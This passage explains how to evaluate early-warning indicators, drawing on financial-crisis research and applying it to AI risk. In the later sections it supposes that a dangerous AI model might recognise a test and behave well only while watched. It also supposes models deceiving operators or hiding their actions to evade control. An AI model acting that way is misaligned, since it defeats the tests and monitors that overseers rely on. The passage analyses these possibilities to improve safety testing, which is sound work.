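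Alessi and Detken found the same pattern when they tested 89 indicators on booms in share and property prices in 18 rich countries. The target event was a boom followed by three years of unusually weak growth, and the horizon was six quarters. At a θ of 0.5, the best indicator was a worldwide measure of how far the ratio of private credit to output had risen above its trend. It had a hit rate of 82 percent, a false-alarm rate of 32 percent and a usefulness of 0.25. At a θ of 0.6, its best threshold was looser, and the two rates rose to 88 and 41 percent. At a θ of 0.2, no indicator had a usefulness above 0.03. One that came close, with a hit rate of 9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, was of almost no use even though its noise-to-signal ratio was better than that of the real exchange rate in the currency study.

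### Rates or numbers of errors

A θ of 0.5 gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which is less neutral than it sounds because the rates have different denominators. The river town had ten floods and 90 quiet springs, so one missed flood adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate, while one false alarm adds only 1.1 points to the false-alarm rate. With θ at 0.5, one missed flood therefore counts as much as nine false alarms.

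In 2013, Sarlin's *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* proposed a correction that multiplies the miss rate by how often events occur and the false-alarm rate by how often they don't. If *p* is the base rate, the loss becomes θ × *p* × miss rate + (1 − θ) × (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate. θ then weighs one missed event against one false alarm, so at a θ of 0.5 the best rule is the one with the fewest errors. In a hundred springs, the three-metre threshold made 21 errors (three misses and 18 false alarms), the four-metre threshold made nine, and never sounding the alarm would have made ten. The correction therefore moves the best threshold from three metres to four, which makes only one fewer error than having no gauge. *Bank Networks from Text* (2014) points out that an imperfect model has trouble beating the policy of always predicting the common outcome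 when events are rare.

Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that small changes in θ can substantially change the results of the corrected version, which makes it hard to use for policy. The arithmetic supports this when events are rare. If the event occurs in one period out of a hundred, judging a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm corresponds to a corrected θ of 0.99, and judging it 198 times as bad corresponds to 0.995. Few policymakers could say which value matches their preferences. They would do better to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The correction also needs a base rate, which nobody has for the gravest AI events.

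If an indicator gives probabilities, choosing a threshold is simpler. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, recommend setting it beforehand from preferences alone, and they report that this makes thresholds more stable and predictions on new data more accurate. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event exceeds 10 percent. At 10 percent, the expected harm is the same with or without an alarm, but the rule works only if the probabilities are accurate.

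### Months, episodes and late alarms

All these rates also depend on what the tester counts. Edison ranked indicators for 28 countries separately by the noise-to-signal ratio, which counts months, and by the share of crises that had at least one signal in the two years before. The real exchange rate ranked first by the ratio and 15th by the share of crises. It signaled for long stretches before some crises, and each month of those stretches counted as a success, but it gave no signal before more than half of the crises.

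Counting crises can also mislead, because an indicator can catch most of them by chance. An alarm that came on at random in 10 percent of months, independently each month, would sound at least once in 92 percent of two-year periods (1 − 0.9²⁴). Real alarms tend to come in runs, so the figure for chance alone would be lower. Still, the real interest rate's 89 percent in the original study is much less impressive than it looks, and its ratio of 0.77 is a better guide to its quality.

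A made-up record with two crises shows how much the results can vary. With a 12-month horizon, it has 24 pre-crisis months and 96 quiet ones. Alarm A is on for the whole year before the first crisis and off before the second. Alarm B comes on only in the last month before each crisis. Each also gives six false alarms, in six separate quiet months.

| Measure | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, counting months | 12 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
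| Hit rate, counting crises | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Hit rate, counting crises with at least three months' notice | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Precision, counting months | 12 of 18 | 2 of 8 |
| Precision, counting each unbroken run as one alarm | 1 of 7 | 2 of 8 |

Alarm A's precision drops from 67 to 14 percent when its twelve months of warning before one crisis count as a single alarm. Alarm B catches both crises or neither, depending on how long the government needs to respond. A tester should therefore first work out the shortest useful lead time and then give no credit for warnings that come later. Alessi and Detken leave out every quarter of a boom from the fourth onwards, because a warning would come too late by then. Their best indicator at a θ of 0.5 was on in 82 percent of the quarters before costly booms, but it gave at least one signal for 95 percent of those booms, counting signals in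 a boom's first three quarters.

If one faulty model deceives operators at five companies in the same week, a tester could record five warnings or one. Recording five is reasonable for measuring how widespread the harm is, but the tester should probably record one when measuring precision, because all five warnings have the same cause and will turn out right or wrong together.

### How much worse is a miss?

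Economists disagree about θ even for financial crises. Alessi and Detken, writing in January 2009, thought a value below 0.5 was realistic for central bankers, although the crisis then under way might have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, but one that ends a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger. It may be criticized even when the alarm was correct, because nobody can observe the crash it prevented. Bespalova instead emphasizes that missed crises are very costly, and says a good threshold should reflect how much errors harm the person who uses the forecast.

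The argument about softening the bust fails for the gravest AI risks. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, they might be unable to repair the damage or use a better threshold later. This is the main reason to set θ high. A second reason is that a developer's own θ is likely to be lower than the public's, because developers lose money when they halt a project, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people.

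People who favour a lower θ can point to the harm false alarms do. Halting a project may delay useful products and let a less careful competitor get ahead. False alarms also make people trust later alarms less, which the loss function leaves out because it assumes that people respond to every alarm. With the threshold at two metres, the river town has 54 alarms in a hundred springs, 45 of them false. If residents came to ignore half of all alarms, they would be ready for only four or five of the ten floods. At three metres there are 25 alarms, and residents who heeded them all would be ready for seven floods. In that case, a lower threshold can leave people unprepared for more floods.

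Alessi and Detken mention an earlier loss function, by Bussière and Fratzscher, in which every alarm adds to the policymaker's loss, even a correct one. That function may suit AI better, since halting a project costs its developer about as much whether or not the danger was real.

A very high θ can also make an indicator unnecessary. In the river gauge example, keeping the alarm on permanently becomes the best policy once a missed flood is more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm. The town should then build a levee instead of relying on the gauge. This break-even point rises as events become rarer. It would be about 5,000 if floods came once in a thousand springs and the gauge were equally accurate. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be many thousands of times worse than halting a project may therefore have a better argument for permanent safeguards than for any current warning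 indicator.

The two sides might agree more easily if each response had its own threshold. A false alarm that leads to a week of extra testing does little harm, so even people who worry about false alarms could accept a low threshold for extra testing. Stopping a project for months needs stronger evidence. The town's official could inspect the riverbanks whenever the gauge passes two metres and order an evacuation only above four.

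## Rare events and short records

The real exchange rate's precision in the currency-crisis study was as high as 67 percent largely because crises were common in the sample. If crises had followed 2 percent of months instead of 28 percent, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, about 10 percent of the alarms would have been correct.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an alarm's precision from its hit rate *h*, its false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *p*:

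precision = *h* × *p* / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is the share of all periods with a correct alarm, and the bottom is the share with any alarm. For an indicator with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a thousand periods would look like this on average:

| Base rate | Events | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
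| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

The indicator has the same false-alarm and miss rates in every row, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from about two in three at a base rate of 20 percent to one in seven at 2 percent.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which here is 80/10, or 8. A base rate of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49, which become 8 to 49 after an alarm, or a probability of 14 percent. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022) gives the example of a medical test with a much higher likelihood ratio, 90, where someone who tests positive for a rare disease is still over 11 times more likely to be well than ill.

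For at least half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate can be at most *h* × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *h* is the hit rate and *p* is the base rate. With a hit rate of 80 percent, that is 1.6 percent at a base rate of 2 percent, and 0.08 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent. This has been a problem in computer security for decades. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that an intrusion detection system needs a very low false-alarm rate because nearly all network activity is innocent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates around one in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand. If a company's monitor checked a million actions by AI agents a day, and ten of them were sabotage, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand false alarms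 a day and at most ten correct ones.

Without help, people are bad at estimating how likely an alarm is to be correct. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient with a positive screening test was to have colon cancer, given a base rate of 0.3 percent, a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. The right answer is about 5 percent, but the physicians' answers ranged from 1 to 99 percent, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. When another 24 physicians got the same facts as counts of patients, 16 found the right answer. Anyone who publishes an indicator's error rates should probably give them as counts too.

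An alarm with low precision can still be useful. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied countries where credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years. A financial crisis began within the next three years in about 40 percent of these cases, compared with roughly 7 percent in normal times. Most alarms based on this pattern would have been false, but a bank regulator would still want to receive them.

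### Why "never" scores so well

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reprints the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
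| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that 96.6 percent of his tornado forecasts were correct. Gilbert, a critic, replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time. When events are rare, accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are right, mostly reflects the quiet periods.

Several other measures give a score of zero to an indicator that never raises an alarm. The Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The Gilbert score is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms, which leaves out the quiet periods with no alarm. The Heidke score is the improvement in accuracy over random forecasts, as a share of the largest improvement possible.

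Stephenson also works out what would have happened if Finley had withdrawn about half of his tornado forecasts by tossing a coin:

| Measure | Finley | Half of alarms withdrawn | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Gilbert score | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0 |

The coin makes the forecasts worse, but their accuracy goes up.

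The Peirce score changes little with the number of false alarms when quiet periods are plentiful. If Finley had given 144 false alarms instead of 72, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, while his precision would have fallen from 28 to 16 percent and his Gilbert score from 0.23 to 0.14. The Gilbert score can also be calculated without knowing how many quiet periods there were, but random forecasts score slightly above zero on it, so it is hard to interpret without the base rate.

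Stephenson shows with a significance test that Finley's tornado forecasts had real skill. A general nevertheless ended them in 1887 because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*.

### What a short record proves

Finley could test his forecasts against 51 tornadoes, but Stephenson still puts the uncertainty in his hit rate at about 13 percentage points either way. Warning indicators for AI risk will have far fewer events to be tested against.

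An indicator with a true hit rate of 80 percent has a 21 percent chance of catching seven events out of seven (0.8⁷). At a true hit rate of 65 percent, the chance is 5 percent. So for an indicator with that record, 65 percent is the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit, the lowest hit rate consistent with the record at that level. For *n* hits out of *n*, the limit is 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 37 percent for three out of three and 86 percent for twenty out of twenty. Showing a hit rate of at least 95 percent takes 59 straight hits. The yield curve's reputation as a recession indicator is based on about nine recessions, and at the pace of US recessions since 1948, 59 would take nearly four centuries.

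To get a best guess of the hit rate rather than a limit, one simple method adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record, giving 8/9, or 89 percent. Stephenson recommends this method for small samples. It treats every hit rate as equally likely beforehand. Both the limit and the best guess assume that nobody picked the indicator because it had caught those seven events, and neither measures the false-alarm rate.

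For false alarms, the formula becomes an upper limit on the rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) when there are no false alarms in *n* quiet periods. With more than about 30 periods, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a trial of an AI evaluation method where none of 20 components set off a false detection. The limit is 13.9 percent, within the 20 percent tolerance the researchers had set in advance. They describe this as an upper bound, not proof that the method has no false positives. When they counted the components separately under different conditions, they got 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4 percent, which they treated as descriptive only.

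Counting months instead of years can make a record seem to contain more evidence than it does. Ten quiet years contain 120 months, and no false alarms in 120 months gives an upper limit of 2.5 percent on the false-alarm rate. But with a twelve-month horizon, the periods following two consecutive months share eleven months, and most indicators change slowly. The record may therefore hold only about ten independent observations, which would put the limit at 26 percent. A single false alarm in those ten years would raise it to 39 percent.

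Economists have tried to use simulation to separate real predictive power from lucky fit. El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013) point out in *Predicting Financial Crises* that the signals method for currency crises long had no way to do this. They built resampling tests, fitted to the features of each dataset, to check whether an indicator scored better than one unrelated to crises would. Indicators that passed usually did about as well on new data.

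Another way to lengthen a record is to pool countries. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) covers crises from 1970 to 2025. Pooled crises provide less information than the same number of independent crises would, because many countries had a crisis in 2008 for much the same reasons.

### Choosing a base rate for an event with no precedent

For an event that has never happened, the usual substitute for a base rate is the frequency in a *reference class*, a group of comparable cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1949 warning that one event belongs to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result". *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) links this problem to events that have happened once or can happen only once. A permanent loss of control over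 AI would be such an event.

For example, someone might estimate the yearly chance of losing control of AI by taking the years of AI so far as the reference class and adding two imaginary years, one with a loss of control and one without. Counting the four years since the release of ChatGPT gives 1/6, or 17 percent. Counting the 70 years since the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name gives 1/72, or 1.4 percent. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the first estimate to 62 percent and the second to 10 percent. Neither starting date is clearly right, because the programs of the 1960s could not have escaped human control, and for most of the last four years models were weaker than today's.

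*A Unifying Perspective* holds that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It cites a suggestion, discussed by the philosopher Alan Hájek, that a frequentist could give the probability that John Smith will live to 61 *given* that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. On this view, probabilities based on different reference classes are answers to different questions. This may resolve the philosophical problem, but a regulator responding to an alarm still has to decide which question to ask.

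Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, object to relying on history at all. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. Some AI catastrophes have been neither seen nor imagined, so they have no historical frequency. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate probabilities and losses. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar, and in one exercise asked insurers to price a scenario involving a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The method can reveal risks that a historical count leaves out, but nobody can check the underwriters' probabilities against outcomes.

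Near misses offer more data. If AI systems slipped out of their operators' control five times a year, and one such case in 500 would have become a disaster without a lucky intervention, the base rate would be about 1 percent a year. But nobody has observed what fraction of near misses would have become disasters. Counts of near misses are also unreliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, says that near misses are poorly documented and that incident data suffer from reporting bias.

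Because meltdowns are rare, nuclear engineers estimate their probability by breaking an accident into steps and multiplying the probabilities of each step. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand, but only if they fail independently. If whatever defeats one defeats all three, they would all fail together one time in ten. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.

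A third approach is to extrapolate from less severe events. Suppose ten AI incidents a year cause at least $1 million of damage, and the number falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in damage. Incidents of at least $1 billion, roughly the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's AI safety law, would then occur once in a hundred years. If the number fell only fivefold at each step, they would occur about once in twelve years. A few years of data on small incidents would hardly be enough to show which rate of decline is right. More seriously, the worst events may have different causes from the small ones. A coding agent that deletes a database makes a mistake its operator can see, but an AI system would have to hide what it was doing to evade control for months.

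Estimates of the base rate can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the method. A tester should therefore publish the likelihood ratio separately and show the precision at several base rates, so that readers who disagree about how likely the event is can use the same result.

### What silence is worth

The absence of an alarm is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. For the indicator with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, so the absence of an alarm would lower a probability of 20 percent to about 5 percent. The strict version of the currency-crisis index missed 91 percent of pre-crisis months. Its ratio is 0.92, so the absence of an alarm would barely change the probability.

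How much a lack of reports tells us also depends on who was looking and how thoroughly. *Missing data as data* points out that if 99 percent of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary must be rare there, but the same result from 10 percent of residents is much weaker evidence. When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to a year without reported AI incidents.

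In AI safety, the most common kind of silence is a clean test, in which a developer sends a model hundreds of harmful requests and it refuses them all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far such a result should change anyone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, a worrying harm rate *p*₁ and an acceptable one *p*₀. The likelihood ratio for zero failures in *n* trials is

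[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

Her main example compares harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent using 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test. A model with the higher rate would have no failures 59 percent of the time, and one with the lower rate 77 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should put the chance of the higher one at 44 percent after a clean result.

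The same clean test is much stronger evidence when the harm is more common. With rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, its likelihood ratio is 0.07, which would lower the probability of the worse rate from 50 to 7 percent. Safety benchmarks work for common harms but fail for rare ones, so Kaur disagrees with critics who call them nearly worthless. The number of prompts a benchmark needs is roughly inversely proportional to the harm's rate. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to reduce the odds of the worse rate when the alternative is half that rate.

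| Worrying harm rate | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites she reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Some harms are rarer than anything in the table. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as a possible rate of unsafe answers from a well-trained model. Such a model would pass a 520-prompt test 99.95 percent of the time, but if it answered ten million similar requests a day, about ten of those answers would be unsafe.

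A test that finds no harmful outputs still sets an upper limit on how often they occur. If there are none in 520 trials, the rate is below 0.57 percent, or one in 174, at 95 percent confidence. Kaur suggests that developers report this limit instead of saying that they saw no harmful outputs.

### Why a sharper test beats a bigger one

The formula also works for *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. The two harm rates then become the probability that an attack succeeds on a dangerous model, which is the test's hit rate, and the probability that it succeeds on an acceptable one, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

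If an attack works on 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. In Kaur's comparison of harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. If the attack instead works on 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, five failed attacks together provide less evidence than that single failure. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but whatever the rates, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how differently the test turns out for dangerous and acceptable models. Red-teamers usually report the success rate, but a high success rate alone doesn't show this difference.

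To measure the miss rate, testers need a model they know to be dangerous in the relevant way. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks on these models succeed. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because someone has to decide which models are acceptable.

All of this assumes that the trials are approximately independent, and they often aren't. Test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0.77 to roughly 0.93.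 Kaur calls substituting the smaller number a rough guide, but correlation certainly makes a clean result more likely even for a dangerous model. For the same reason, a hundred attacks by one expert, each building on the last, count as one trial.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make the correction. In 2023, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response from its Claude 2 model that was worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 were bad, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each.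 Neither count can be used directly as a number of independent trials. When a rate is reported as 0 percent with no denominator, readers cannot even tell whether the count was zero.

Independence fails most seriously when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of noticing the test and behaving well throughout. It would then pass at least 30 percent of the time, however long the test, so the likelihood ratio could never fall below 0.3. Someone who began at even odds would still have to put the probability of danger at 23 percent or higher after a million clean answers.

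## Testing with only what was known at the time

Testing an indicator on past events requires its values from before each event, and those values have often been revised since. In September 1974, the US leading index was still rising, ten months after a recession had begun. *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) compares the September 1974 version of the index with the December 1989 version, which seems to predict the same recession well. Statisticians had corrected some of the underlying figures by then, but the more important change was that the Commerce Department had rebuilt the index after it missed the recession. A tester who used the 1989 version would count a successful warning that nobody could have received at the time.

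*Real-time data* are the figures as they stood on the date of the forecast, before later revisions. Economists who test with them need an archive of old versions, because statistical agencies usually replace a figure when they revise it.

### Four tests, from easiest to hardest

| Test | What the tester uses | What can still flatter the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to past data | The same events to choose the indicator and to score it | A threshold or formula that suits those events by luck |
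| Held-out period | Later events that played no part in the choice, with today's figures | Corrections and redefinitions made after the events |
| Held-out period with real-time data | Later events, with the figures as they stood | The tester's own knowledge of what happened |
| Published forecasts | Forecasts that someone published before the event | Luck, or forgotten failures |

A model that fits past crises well may still predict later ones poorly. In *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) compared four machine-learning methods with a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability. The machine-learning methods fitted past crises almost perfectly, but on later data they did worse than the logit model, and often worse than a rule that ignores the indicators. Machine-learning methods have many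 more adjustable parts, so they can fit chance patterns in a short record along with any real ones.

Moore's check of his 1950 list against later business cycles was a held-out test. When such a test uses real-time data, the size of the revisions matters, and revisions can be large. The US government first reported that output grew at an annual rate of 5.2 percent in early 1977. By 1981 the official figure for the same quarter was 9.6 percent, and by 2004 it was 4.9 percent. Croushore also describes a 1969 study by Rosanne Cole, who found that using preliminary data doubled the error of a model that forecast consumer spending.

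Revisions don't always matter so much. Croushore and his colleague Tom Stark found that using the latest data instead of real-time data clearly improved forecasts of inflation but did not improve forecasts of output growth overall. A tester therefore has to check each indicator separately.

Published forecasts are the hardest test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1992) examined how their own experimental indexes had done since 1988. The indexes performed well until the summer of 1990, then failed to forecast the sharp fall in economic activity that autumn. But such tests take years, or decades for rare events.

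### The leading index as people saw it

Until 1991, most evaluations of the leading index used the final, revised version. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch, two economists working at the Federal Reserve, built an archive of more than 70,000 entries, covering every preliminary, partly revised and final estimate the Commerce Department had published since the index began in 1968. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) explain in *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* that the final version was unsuitable because the department kept correcting the data, and also changed the weights and swapped components afterwards to make the index lead better.

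In a companion paper, *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) forecast industrial production month by month, using the version of the index in print at the time. Each month, they re-estimated how past values of the index and of production were related to later production. For comparison, they also made forecasts from past production alone. If the index contained useful information, adding it should have reduced the forecast errors.

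The revised index of leading indicators substantially improved forecasts of production. With the index as first published, the advantage disappeared, and in many cases the forecasts from past production alone were the best, according to a summary by Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*. Croushore says that the index "does not lead and it does not indicate".

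The result applied to an index that had more than fifty years of research behind it and that newspapers reported every month. But Diebold and Rudebusch had removed two advantages at once, the corrected data and the later choice of components, and they suspected that the choice of components explained the result.

### What the replies restored

McGuckin and Ozyildirim, economists at the Conference Board, the index's new publisher, answered the criticism in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003). They extended the archive to 407 monthly versions, ending in October 2002, and forecast the growth of the coincident index, which combines employment, income, sales and industrial production. They measured growth over spans of up to nine months, whereas Diebold and Rudebusch had used monthly levels and monthly changes. The table shows the average squared forecast error across 36 models,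 in the paper's units.

| Forecast period | Without the leading index | With the index as published | With the revised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | 8.03 | 7.39 | 5.31 |
| 1968–1988 | 10.94 | 10.11 | 6.88 |
| 1989–2002 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 2.97 |

Over the whole period, the published index reduced the error by 8 percent and the revised index by 34 percent. The published index helped in 33 of the 36 models, but about three-quarters of the revised index's apparent value came from hindsight.

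McGuckin and Ozyildirim also tested whether the index's new components merely fit the past better. They rebuilt the index for 1989 to 2002 from real-time data, once with the components chosen in 1989 and once with those chosen in 1996. Up to 1996, the two lists did about equally well, reducing the forecast error by 16 and 17 percent. Over the full period, the 1996 list reduced it by 12 percent, while the 1989 list made the forecasts slightly worse. The new list therefore gained its advantage after the Conference Board had chosen it, which is good evidence that the change did more than improve the fit to past data.

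The same experiment shows how much revised data alone can exaggerate an indicator's accuracy. With the 1989 components, the index was useless over the full period when tested on real-time data, but appeared to reduce the error by 14 percent when tested on revised data.

According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, most changes to the list had practical reasons: an agency stopped publishing a series, a better measure of the same thing became available, or an old series became too erratic. They concede that the 1996 list also removed two false signals from the historical record, and that they can't rule out some selection for fit. They also reproduced Diebold and Rudebusch's negative result on the longer record with the original models, so the disagreement was mainly about how to forecast with the index.

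Heij and colleagues found a problem with the Conference Board's models, which a companion study had also used. Most of the models (24 of 36, by the equations in the paper) forecast growth over a period that had already partly passed. For example, a model might use data up to May to "forecast" growth over the nine months ending in June, when eight of those months were over. Both sides had also used revised figures for the past values of whatever they were forecasting, which no forecaster would have had at the time. This gave an unfair advantage to the forecasts without the leading index, so it may have made the index look worse than it was.

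Heij and colleagues then ran their own test for 1989 to 2009, with real-time data for every input. Unlike Diebold and Rudebusch, they found that the leading index improved forecasts of industrial production, reducing the error by 7 to 15 percent. They did not find the benefit for the coincident index that McGuckin and Ozyildirim had reported. The result for production may have been better because revisions to the production figures had become smaller since 1989.

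Their test of recession forecasts is more relevant to a warning indicator. They turned the growth forecasts into probabilities of a recession in the next six months. All the methods missed the 2001 recession and the early stage of the one that began around the start of 2008. The method that gave the highest probabilities during recessions also gave the most false signals during expansions. The smaller average error in ordinary months is an achievement, but it did not bring timely warning of either recession.

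Another approach is to improve the first reading of the index. Three of its ten components (two series on manufacturers' orders, and the money supply) arrive a month late, so the Conference Board fills the gap with projections. Bouwman and Jacobs (2005), in *Forecasting with real-time macroeconomic data*, used better projections and treated each early figure as the final figure plus an error of typical size. This brought the first release of the index 10 to 14 percent closer to its final value. However, they set aside revisions due to redefinition, the kind that changed the 1974 record most. They also did not test whether their method would improve a recession warning.

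### Crisis warning systems after 1997

Economists had designed several currency-crisis models before the Thai baht collapsed in July 1997, so the Asian crisis could be used to test those models on data that had not been used to build them. Berg and Pattillo examined how useful three of the models would have been to IMF staff in 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, the signals method, in which each indicator has its own alarm, was somewhat informative but unreliable.

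Edison enlarged the signals system and found that the Asian economies had shown signs of vulnerability months before the 1997 crisis. But her system also often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. She concluded that it could help identify countries that needed a closer look, as long as economists continued their usual monitoring. South Korea, which was hit hard, was not among the 20 countries in the original sample. The original system therefore could not have warned about South Korea, and a test restricted to that sample would not count it as a miss.

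Edison, writing in 2000, thought a Goldman Sachs model had done reasonably well. It signalled trouble three months ahead in Brazil, Ecuador and Turkey but missed the pressure on Colombia's currency. Four cases are too few to judge a model by, especially without a count of false alarms.

IMF staff have kept a more systematic record, tracking several models from 1999 using only the information they had at the time. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports the results for four of them. One of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while the evidence for the other was unclear. The two short-horizon models, both from the private sector, generally performed poorly.

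This is stronger evidence than most published results, because the forecasts were made before the outcomes occurred. A model also beat the human analysts, who could use any information they liked, which is encouraging. But all four models had looked good enough for someone to adopt, and only one clearly justified adoption.

Most later studies of crisis models have not used real-time data. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) point out in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* that Alessi and Detken's study of asset-price booms, despite having "Real Time" in its title, used the latest revised figures and adjusted only for the delay before publication. Its best indicator's hit rate of 82 percent and false-alarm rate of 32 percent may therefore be too favourable, as Alessi and Detken themselves warned.

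Boonman and colleagues describe an economic series whose value for 2012 changed substantially over time. The forecast was 4.5 in 2011 and 0.2 in 2012. The first official figure, published in 2013, was −2.3, and by 2015 it had been revised to −6.9. An alarm set at −5 would go off for 2012 if tested on the 2015 figure, but it would not have gone off in 2012, when the people in charge saw a forecast of 0.2.

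Boonman and colleagues fitted two warning systems, the signals method and a logit model, to data for eight Latin American and European countries up to 2009, then tested them on 2010 to 2014. Both systems predicted crises less well with early estimates than with revised data. The researchers recommend working on better forecasts of the indicators themselves, which would help.

### Two verdicts on 2008

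After the 2008 financial crisis, two studies reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, examined 107 countries and more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. These included bank regulation, house and share prices, foreign reserves and trade imbalances. They measured how badly each country suffered by combining the changes in its output, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate during 2008. Most causes that economists commonly cite had no detectable link with the damage. They concluded that early warning systems deserve scepticism, since such systems must predict when a crisis will happen as well as which countries it will hurt.

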